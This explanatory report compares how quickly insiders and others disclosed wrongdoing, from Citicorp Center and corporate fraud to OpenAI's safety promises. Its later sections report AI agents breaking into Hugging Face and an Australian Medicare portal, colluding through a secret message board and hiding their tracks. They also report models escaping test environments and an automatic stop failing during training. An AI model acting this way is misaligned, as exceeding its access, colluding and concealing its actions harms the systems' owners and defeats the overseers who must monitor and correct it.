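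LeMessurier flew to New York on 24 July and confirmed the problem. After consulting wind-tunnel experts in Canada, he calculated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would hit New York about once every 16 years. With the 410-ton concrete block that damped the building's swaying working, the interval would be 55 years, but the block needed electricity, which a storm might cut off. At those rates, the chance of a collapse within ten years would have been about 48% without the block and 17% with it.

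He considered keeping quiet but told lawyers for his insurers on 1 August, Citicorp on 2 August and New York's building officials on 8 August. Welders worked at night, covering more than 200 joints with steel plates two inches thick. They had repaired the most critical joints by 1 September, when a hurricane headed for the city before turning out to sea. They finished in October.

LeMessurier was a contractor who learned of the danger through his job, so he counts as an insider. Disclosure took about two weeks if the count ends when he told city officials, and the harm never occurred. Publication took almost 17 years. Morgenstern overheard the story at a party, according to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*, and published it in May 1995. If he had missed that party, the Citicorp Center case might still be unknown.

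Disclosure was easier in LeMessurier's case than in the four scandals. He had found the flaw himself, had the authority to say so, and came with a remedy. The repairs cost somewhere between $4.3 million and more than $8 million, on a building that had cost $175 million. Volkswagen had no cheap way to make its diesels legal and keep them attractive, and Theranos had no working machine to substitute. Boeing could have made MCAS compare the plane's two sensors, but that risked drawing attention to the software and triggering the simulator training Boeing wanted to avoid. LeMessurier's insurer paid $2 million towards Citicorp's costs, nobody sued him, and his reputation improved, whereas most of the whistleblowers in the fraud study suffered for speaking.

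The official response was less admirable. On 8 August, Citicorp told the press that there was no danger, using a minor point about wind data that LeMessurier had supplied. Kremer notes in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* that the acting building commissioner and LeMessurier also made misleading statements. Officials planned to evacuate 156 city blocks if a storm came, but did not warn the people who lived and worked there. LeMessurier later defended this as a white lie that spared people needless terror. In a similar hypothetical case, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers concluded that avoiding panic does not justify withholding such information from thousands of people over a long period.

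The secrecy may also have left other buildings at risk, because other engineers could not learn from the mistake. Kremer reports that in 1996 LeMessurier told an audience at MIT that he thought another building, about 50 storeys high, was likely to collapse, and refused to name it.

Much of the story rests on LeMessurier's own account, and some of his colleagues remember it differently. Robert McNamara, the managing principal on the project, told Kremer that LeMessurier had considered diagonal winds during the design and decided that they did not matter, and that he and LeMessurier had discussed the change to bolts. If so, LeMessurier knew about both the winds and the bolts years before 1978 but had not connected them. 99% Invisible reports that the student, Diane Hartley, never spoke to him.

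The tower may not have been in as much danger as LeMessurier thought. Duthinh's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* argues that he treated a diagonal wind as two steady winds hitting adjacent sides at full strength together. Real gusts do not coincide like that. When researchers applied a modern computer method to wind-tunnel data for a similar building, head-on winds loaded the braces more than diagonal ones. The original tests, which included neighbouring buildings, had also found that head-on winds had the greater overturning effect. The repairs still had other grounds, including the missing safety margin. But nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen, so the claim that the repairs prevented one depends on the calculations.

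### Challenger and the cases nobody sees

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, also warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers' warning came before the harm, but it stayed with the company and its customer, NASA. If an engineer had phoned a newspaper that night, lead over harm would have been positive, but only by hours, which would probably have been too short to stop the launch. Like Citicorp Center, Challenger has become a standard case in engineering ethics courses, in its case because the shuttle was lost. If the seals had held, few people outside the programme would have heard of the objection, and managers might have cited the flight as proof that the engineers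 worried too much.

Silence also keeps some cases from ever coming to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and these auditors, along with regulators, investors and journalists, examined them unusually closely. About three times as much fraud came to light at these companies as elsewhere, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies and the extra scrutiny caught every fraud, only about one fraud in three normally comes to light. The scrutiny probably missed some, so the true share could be even lower.

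The assumption about Andersen's clients is the weak point, because a lax auditor could have attracted dishonest companies. The researchers allowed for differences such as industry and region, but the share detected ranged from 29% to 52% depending on how they defined fraud. They also counted alleged misconduct that no court had tested. The estimate still suggests that in many cases nobody seems to have spoken at all, so scandals in which insiders spoke late are not the worst ones.

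### How long frauds last and who reveals them

ACFE has the broadest recent figures on how long frauds last. Between July and September 2025 it asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and it used 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

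The kinds of fraud most similar to the four scandals lasted longer. False financial statements went undetected for a median of 24 months, and frauds by owners and executives for 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees. Theranos was exposed in the press about two years after it launched its tests, which is typical of this group. Volkswagen sold its rigged cars for more than seven years before exposure, which would put it among the slowest 5%. The median duration was 12 months whether a fraud had one perpetrator, two, or three or more.

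Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. People who did not use a hotline or another formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor. Only 1% of the organisations told the media afterwards.

These numbers are a poor guide to corporate wrongdoing like Volkswagen's. The survey covers frauds against the employer, so a person who tips off management is helping the organisation rather than accusing it. It excludes frauds that nobody found and cases where the examiner could not identify the culprit. Examiners also chose their largest case, which may make the typical fraud seem larger and longer-lasting than it is.

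The 2009 study of whistleblowers is closer to the four scandals because it covers wrongdoing by the companies themselves. Dyck and colleagues started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They removed cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles on each to find out who had set off the scandal. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

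Employees revealed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each revealed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The journalists' share rose to 24% when weighted by the size of the resulting fines and settlements, which suggests that they concentrate on the biggest stories. The ranking may understate employees' role, since a reporter's story can begin with a tip from an employee the reporter never mentions.

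The researchers credited whoever started the chain of events, even if the press had celebrated someone else. They credited a regional edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee often called its whistleblower. By the same rule, credit would probably go to the people behind the road tests for Volkswagen, the crash investigators for the 737 MAX, and the employees for Theranos and Facebook. As the researchers acknowledge, their sample leaves out frauds that nobody caught and those that companies stopped before the public heard of them. Citicorp Center would have been left out too, even if its flaw had been a fraud.

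## Employee disclosures about OpenAI's safety promises, 2023 to 2024

Between 17 May and 12 July 2024, reporters published five accounts, mostly from current and former employees, of how OpenAI had neglected a safety promise or kept a problem quiet. In the four corporate scandals, harm had begun before any insider told an outsider. At OpenAI there was often no identifiable harm, and in some episodes it is unclear exactly what the company had promised.

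The evidence is also weaker, because nobody pleaded guilty and many of the people who spoke were anonymous. The best records are internal documents obtained by the news site Vox and OpenAI's own replies, in which the company conceded more than one might expect.

### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed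 at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with its work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Its share of the company's quarterly budget was much smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the six said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, with Sutskever's vote, and then reinstated him within days. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The knowledge date therefore lies between July and November 2023, and time to disclosure was 6 to 10 months.

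The pledge was ambiguous. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023, the team could have expected 200 chips in the first year under the first reading, 50 under the second and 10 or 20 under the third. A budget far below 20% would break the pledge under the first reading but might satisfy the third. Nobody has published the figure needed to test the second.

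OpenAI had also promised the chips for work on the problem, to which it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done by other teams. The pledge covered 20% of the chips OpenAI had secured "to date" in July 2023, which would be only 2% of its total if its stock grew tenfold. The South China Morning Post left "to date" out of its report, which made the pledge sound larger. A promise this loose is hard to break before its four years end in July 2027, but the refusals and the closure of the team suggest that OpenAI had stopped trying to keep it.

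Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever, and explained why on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He did not mention the 20%; that detail came from Kahn's sources four days later. Leike wanted OpenAI to put the safety of its future systems ahead of new products. Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do", according to The Blaze. In a longer post, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building over theories about controlling later ones.

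OpenAI moved the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work, and at the end of May it announced a new safety and security committee. A former researcher quoted in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) said that by August nearly half of the staff working on the safety of AGI, a hypothetical AI that could do anything a person can, had left. In October the company also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving (Fortune, 2024).

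On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as the promise made in July 2023, but the new version could also include safety work on products already on sale. As far as is known, by the end of 2026 OpenAI had not published figures that would let an outsider check either version. No harm from the shortfall is documented, and nobody has shown that research the team could not do would have prevented a later failure.

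### The exit agreements

On the day Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported one reason former OpenAI employees rarely criticised the company. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in its future profits that they earned over several years. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release, though some had only a week, according to Gizmodo. The release forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed, Piper wrote in a passage quoted by Willison. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned.

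Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Five days after her first article, Piper published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 for the company that handled staff equity, and Gizmodo reported that papers signed by senior executives contained the threat to take equity back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But according to Vox's follow-up, which Hasnain quotes, Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose the equity. Altman's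 signature does not prove that he read the clause, though it makes his denial harder to accept.

Disclosure took about 13 months counting from Altman's signature, or about five years counting from 2019. Departing employees kept discovering the exit terms, which forbade them to say so. Theranos had used lawyers to pursue individuals it suspected of talking, whereas OpenAI's exit terms put pressure on everyone who left, whether or not they had anything to report. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both.

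OpenAI had made no public promise about exit terms, so the terms broke no safety commitment. The documented harm is slight, since the company says nobody lost equity. The terms also did less visible harm by keeping people silent, and nobody can say how many warnings they prevented.

About a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, and said it would drop the ban from its standard paperwork. It appears to have kept this promise. In April 2025 twelve former employees signed a court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was still in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose money if Musk won. Musk lost in May 2026, when the judge accepted a jury's verdict and dismissed his claims,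 according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Miller's (2026) *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* reports that several witnesses had rejected his charge that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. But the case concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict is weak evidence about whether the company kept any particular promise.

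### The "right to warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety". Altman seemed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the exit papers. He told the *New York Times*, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to give it up.

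On 4 June he and other current and former employees of OpenAI published an open letter, known by its title phrase, a "right to warn". Two people who had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, one of them still employed there. Several of the signatories from OpenAI withheld their names because they feared retaliation. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to do four things:

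- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening people's equity over it.
- Set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body.
- Let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Refrain from punishing people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

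Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had also advised Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge. He pointed out that whistleblower law usually protects people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried the signatories was legal. An employee who revealed that OpenAI had broken a voluntary promise might have had no protection. OpenAI replied that it already had channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

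The letter gave few examples. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the *Times* article contained only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, and that Microsoft denied it. The signatories could fairly answer that people bound by confidentiality cannot give details, but without details the public could not judge how serious their concerns were. The companies did not adopt the four points together. In 2025, California met part of the request with a law that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that by October 2026 former insiders were testifying openly to the New York City Council about the danger of losing control of AI.

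### Microsoft's test in India

Kokotajlo's one specific complaint concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up a process in 2021 for the board to review powerful models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". According to Kokotajlo, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said colleagues told him that the board had not approved the test. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

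Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the *Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft reportedly corrected his statement soon after publication, conceding that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed it. If so, Kokotajlo was right on the central point, though his account was second-hand. Shaw's denial had been plausible because, according to Semafor, Microsoft had said in February 2023 that it had been testing chatbots based on earlier models in India since late 2020. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel disputed a claim that Altman knew of the test and did not mention it at a meeting he attended.

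On 23 November 2022 a user in India posted replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange, but noted that it resembled what other people saw after Bing's public launch in February 2023. It isn't clear whether this chatbot was running GPT-4. If these replies count as harm, lead over harm was minus 18 months and time to disclosure was about 18 months.

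The promise in this episode was the easiest of the five to break, because any use of the model before the board had reviewed it would be a violation, although a company could argue that a small trial is not a deployment. Microsoft's description of the rule appeared in 2023, after the test, so the rule may have been only an internal one in 2022. Kokotajlo also said that the board rarely slowed anything down. As far as is known, neither company has published the board's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has held back any model since.

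### A week to test GPT-4o

In July 2023 OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Later that year OpenAI created a "preparedness" team to run such tests. The team's first major task was testing GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Three people told the *Washington Post* (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that managers had pressed the testers to finish in time for the launch. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

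The article appeared on 12 July 2024, and Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) summarised it the same day. Time to disclosure was therefore about two months, the shortest of the five. A member of the preparedness team anonymously confirmed much of the story. He said the tests had taken a single week, which was enough but "squeezed", and added, "Let's not do it again." Fortune later gave the testing time as nine days, which may include some preparation.

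By his account, he had warned Murati, the chief technology officer, in April that time would be short, and they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. He said the team had also rehearsed the tests and booked evaluators in several cities. The plan would have worked only if the testers recognised a problem within days and the company's leaders were willing to change the product just before launch.

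OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied cutting corners. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's published safety report, lists more than 100 outside testers, who worked from early March to late June. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers looked for many kinds of misbehaviour over several months, while the week was for tests of catastrophic risks. The outside testing also continued for about six weeks after the launch, which fits Held's statement that OpenAI had held back some audio and visual features to continue safety work.

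It is hard to call the week of testing a breach of the White House pledge. The pledge required testing but set no minimum length, so a week satisfied its wording if the tests were adequate. Nobody has published a result that the testers missed for lack of time. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety* mentions lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for cases of self-harm, and at least one of them cites the hurried launch of GPT-4o. But the shortened tests concerned weapons, hacking and similar dangers, so another month of them would probably not have revealed a risk to a distressed user.

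Held promised more time for testing in future. The best evidence that OpenAI has since let safety results delay a product is from October 2026, when it told British MPs that it had scrapped the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't refuse enough" (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). But three months earlier, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts thought other OpenAI models might already have passed a limit at which the company's own rules required a pause.

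### The intrusion into internal messages

On 4 July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. Managers told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

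Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on Superalignment, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to keep foreign governments, especially China's, from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking information. He said the dismissal was political, and the company denied that his security concerns had caused it. He alluded to the intrusion on a podcast in June 2024, a month before the newspaper gave the details. Time to disclosure was about 14 months from the staff meeting, and lead over harm was negative because the theft came first. Nobody has shown that anyone used the stolen information.

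It is hard to identify a public promise that OpenAI broke. The White House commitment to protect unreleased models came in July 2023, months after the break-in, and the hacker had not taken a model. The company had not promised to announce thefts of other information. Looking for broken promises by comparing conduct with a text can therefore miss incidents that the public had good reason to want to know about. By September 2026 OpenAI had a formal process for publicly reporting worrying behaviour by its models, which is a different matter from break-ins by outsiders, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).

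### The complaint to the SEC

The *Washington Post* reported on 13 July 2024 that anonymous whistleblowers had written to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to a reward for reporting violations and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to investigate, fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, and make it hand over all such contracts and tell current and former staff about their rights.

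Unlike the open letter, the complaint rested on an existing law. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations, and the regulator had applied it to privately owned companies. In September 2023 it fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI's agreements could therefore have broken the rule as soon as staff signed them, even if the company never enforced them.

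OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers. Senator Charles Grassley, a long-standing supporter of whistleblower laws, wrote to Altman about the complaint and asked for evidence. The SEC is not known to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint, so nobody has established whether the agreements broke the rule.

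### Disclosure after the breach and after the harm

| Episode | Knowledge date | Outside disclosure | Time to disclosure | Documented harm | Lead over harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing pledge | July to November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 to 10 months | None | No harm to count from |
| Test in India | Late 2022 | June 2024 | About 18 months | Hostile replies, unverified | About −18 months |
| Testing of GPT-4o | May 2024 | By July 2024 | About 2 months | None linked to the tests | No harm to count from |
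| Exit agreements | 2019, or April 2023 at the latest | May 2024 | 13 months to 5 years | No equity lost, by OpenAI's account | Cannot be dated |
| Intrusion | By April 2023 | June 2024 | About 14 months | Theft of technical details | −14 months or worse |

All five disclosures came after the conduct they described, but those about computing and GPT-4o came before any documented harm. This would have been impossible at Volkswagen, where the breach harmed people from the first car sold. A promise about future dangers can be broken for years before anyone gets hurt, so insiders can still help by disclosing a breach late.

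An early disclosure is useful only if it changes something. By the time the public heard about the computing pledge, the team it was meant for was gone, and by the time it heard about the GPT-4o tests, people had been using the model for two months. If an employee had gone to a reporter in April 2024, when the preparedness team already expected to be short of time, the team might have gotten more time before the launch. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within about a week, probably because it lost little by giving up a threat it said it had never used, whereas honouring the computing pledge would have taken chips away from products.

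## AI developers in 2025 and 2026: who revealed what, and when

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI did not realise until 20 July, four days after the victim had told the public, that its own agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were responsible.

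In 2024, current and former employees supplied most of the news about OpenAI's neglected promises. In 2025 and 2026, companies, victims, reporters and outside researchers were more often the first to disclose problems. The table covers the main disclosures up to early December 2026. "Press" means reporters published the information first, from unnamed sources, some of whom may have been employees. "None identified" means that nobody has pointed to a specific public promise that the conduct broke.

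| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | First revealed by | Public promise broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases a model before its safety report | March 2025 | March 2025 | Outsiders, from public documents | Alleged, Google disagrees |
| xAI misses its deadline for a safety policy | May 2025 | May 2025 | Outsiders, from public documents | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February 2026 | February 2026 | Company | No, withdrawn openly |
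| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July | Victim | None identified |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Company | None identified |
| OpenAI's newest model reportedly shows less of its reasoning | Not known | 1 September | Press | None identified |
| Google models break into outside systems during tests | May 2026 | September | Press | None identified |
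| Six cases of worrying behaviour by OpenAI models | Not known | 16 September | Company | None identified |
| OpenAI agents break into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 24 September | Victim | None identified |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites and post users' images | Not known | 25 September | Company | None identified |
| Automatic stop fails during an OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | Within a week | Company | None identified |
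| OpenAI and Anthropic examine tens of thousands of incidents | 2026 | 26 September | Press | None identified |
| OpenAI executives reject staff warnings about monitoring | Months before July 2026 | 29 September | Insiders | None identified |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | By 1 October 2026 | 1 October | Press | Disputed |
| OpenAI agents hide their tracks on government sites | Not known | 1 October | Outside testers | None identified |
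| Google DeepMind forbids lifelong criticism in contracts | 2024 or earlier | 21 October | Insiders | None identified |
| Staff fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release | 2026 | 24 November | Insiders and others, unnamed | None identified |
| Anthropic circulates a draft federal AI law | 2026 | By early December | Leak, source unknown | None identified |

### Promises withdrawn or missed

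Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 was public from the start, and anyone could compare the new text with the old one, so nobody needed to leak it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and the third version dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

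Anthropic withdrew the pledge rather than breaking it, unless it should have paused while the old wording was still in force, which nobody has shown. The public may be no better off than if Anthropic had broken it. People who had relied on the pledge lost it either way, and an employee who saw the company continue without adequate safeguards in March would have had no broken promise to report.

In 2025, outsiders found two lapses by checking what companies had failed to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish its safety report until April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment to openness about safety testing that it and other developers had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and said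 an updated version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the updated policy in August.

Neither case required an insider, because anyone could see that a document was missing. But this kind of checking works only for promises to publish something. Outsiders cannot tell from a website whether the tests behind a safety report were any good, or whether the company acted on the results.

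### Break-ins by AI agents

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, a day after making the connection. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a detailed report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, as Forlini noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). On 5 August OpenAI told a security conference that its agents had worked together through a secret message board. It published a fuller account, a 37-page technical report, on 26 August.

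METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the dangers of AI models, released a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* reported, and OpenAI concluded that it had inadvertently trained them to communicate and to cheat. Hugging Face could tell the public within three days what had happened, but only OpenAI could explain why.

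The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The cases dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Google had similar incidents in May and confirmed them in September, after a press report.

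On 18 June, OpenAI agents entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and read files that were not public. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public two weeks after that.

Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* noted that most of these announcements came weeks or months late. The companies generally did not know at the time what their models were doing, which may explain some of the delay. We cannot measure the time to disclosure for the Medicare portal intrusion because nobody has published the date when OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI's staff reported it within days if they found it in early September while searching old records, but kept quiet for about two months if they found it in July. Altman said that week, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked",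 and explained that the company had enormous logs to go through.

OpenAI first promised to investigate and report "unexpected or concerning behavior" on 16 September, when it disclosed six cases, according to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026). It had told Australia six days earlier, so the 84 days cannot have broken that promise. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites, including two run by the SEC, in ways it had not expected, though it did not consider these break-ins. The same day it confirmed 53 cases in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites.

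On 20 September, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the automatic stop failed. OpenAI disclosed the incident within a week and paused training of its most capable models. The Medicare intrusion had taken much longer to become public.

Outside researchers kept finding things that OpenAI had not reported. On 25 September, a group of engineers and researchers published new details of the Hugging Face incident. A week later, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after entering government websites without permission, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. By then the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, had reportedly opened a broad investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation could establish breaches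 that the public record does not yet support.

### The warnings before July

In 2026, insiders revealed that some of them had seen the danger before the intrusion. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months earlier because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the article, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, the company did not add any security in response.

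The newspaper saw the emails, so the employees almost certainly gave the warnings. The claim that executives ignored or dismissed those warnings comes partly from the employees themselves. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also accepted that it needed to improve its security faster.

Better monitoring might have made a difference, since the agents had exchanged messages for about two months before the intrusion. On 20 September, OpenAI's new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours because the automatic stop had failed. A similar monitor in May would probably have drawn attention to the messages, but it is less certain that managers with a release date to meet would then have stopped the tests.

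Lead over harm was negative because the newspaper's report came 103 days after the Medicare intrusion and 80 days after the Hugging Face one began. The employees may have spoken to the reporters somewhat earlier, but nothing suggests they did so before July.

Outsiders also struggled to get OpenAI's attention. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems that could have let them read staff messages. The head of information security first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised and paid them $6,500. In September another group reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats, but the report languished until one of the group's members contacted friends at the company.

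OpenAI was more receptive to internal warnings after the scandal. On 28 September, it announced that it would scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers had raised security concerns. Their warning succeeded where the spring emails had not, but by then OpenAI was already under investigation and in the news every day.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, including cases in which models got around safeguards or escaped from test environments (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Axios attributed the number to unnamed sources, who may have included employees. If so, this was a fairly important revelation, because the companies had disclosed only a handful of cases.

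The number is less alarming than it sounds because it combines failed and successful attempts, and includes deliberate provocation as well as ordinary use. Developers run their models hundreds of thousands of times in testing. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused tangible harm. But the companies have not published a breakdown, so the public cannot tell how many resembled the Medicare intrusion.

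### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in early September and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". His posts spread worldwide, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that AI development should slow down.

Coxon offered a judgement. An outside organisation, METR, had prompted him to speak with its report on the Hugging Face incident, published days earlier. It was also already known that many AI researchers thought their work might end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, as Wiblin notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. But an employee who gives up his job is harder to dismiss than a chief executive who warns of disaster and carries on, and Coxon's resignation had more effect than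 most of the year's factual disclosures.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its preparedness framework, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, and oversaw safety reports for 12 major model launches. He then wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He objected to the company releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted standards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

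Few people were probably better placed than Robinson to say whether OpenAI had broken its own framework, but the newspaper's account of his essay mentions no launch at which it did. He criticised a policy that OpenAI had defended openly, so his essay was also mainly an expert judgement. If he knew of a specific breach, confidentiality may have kept him from describing it.

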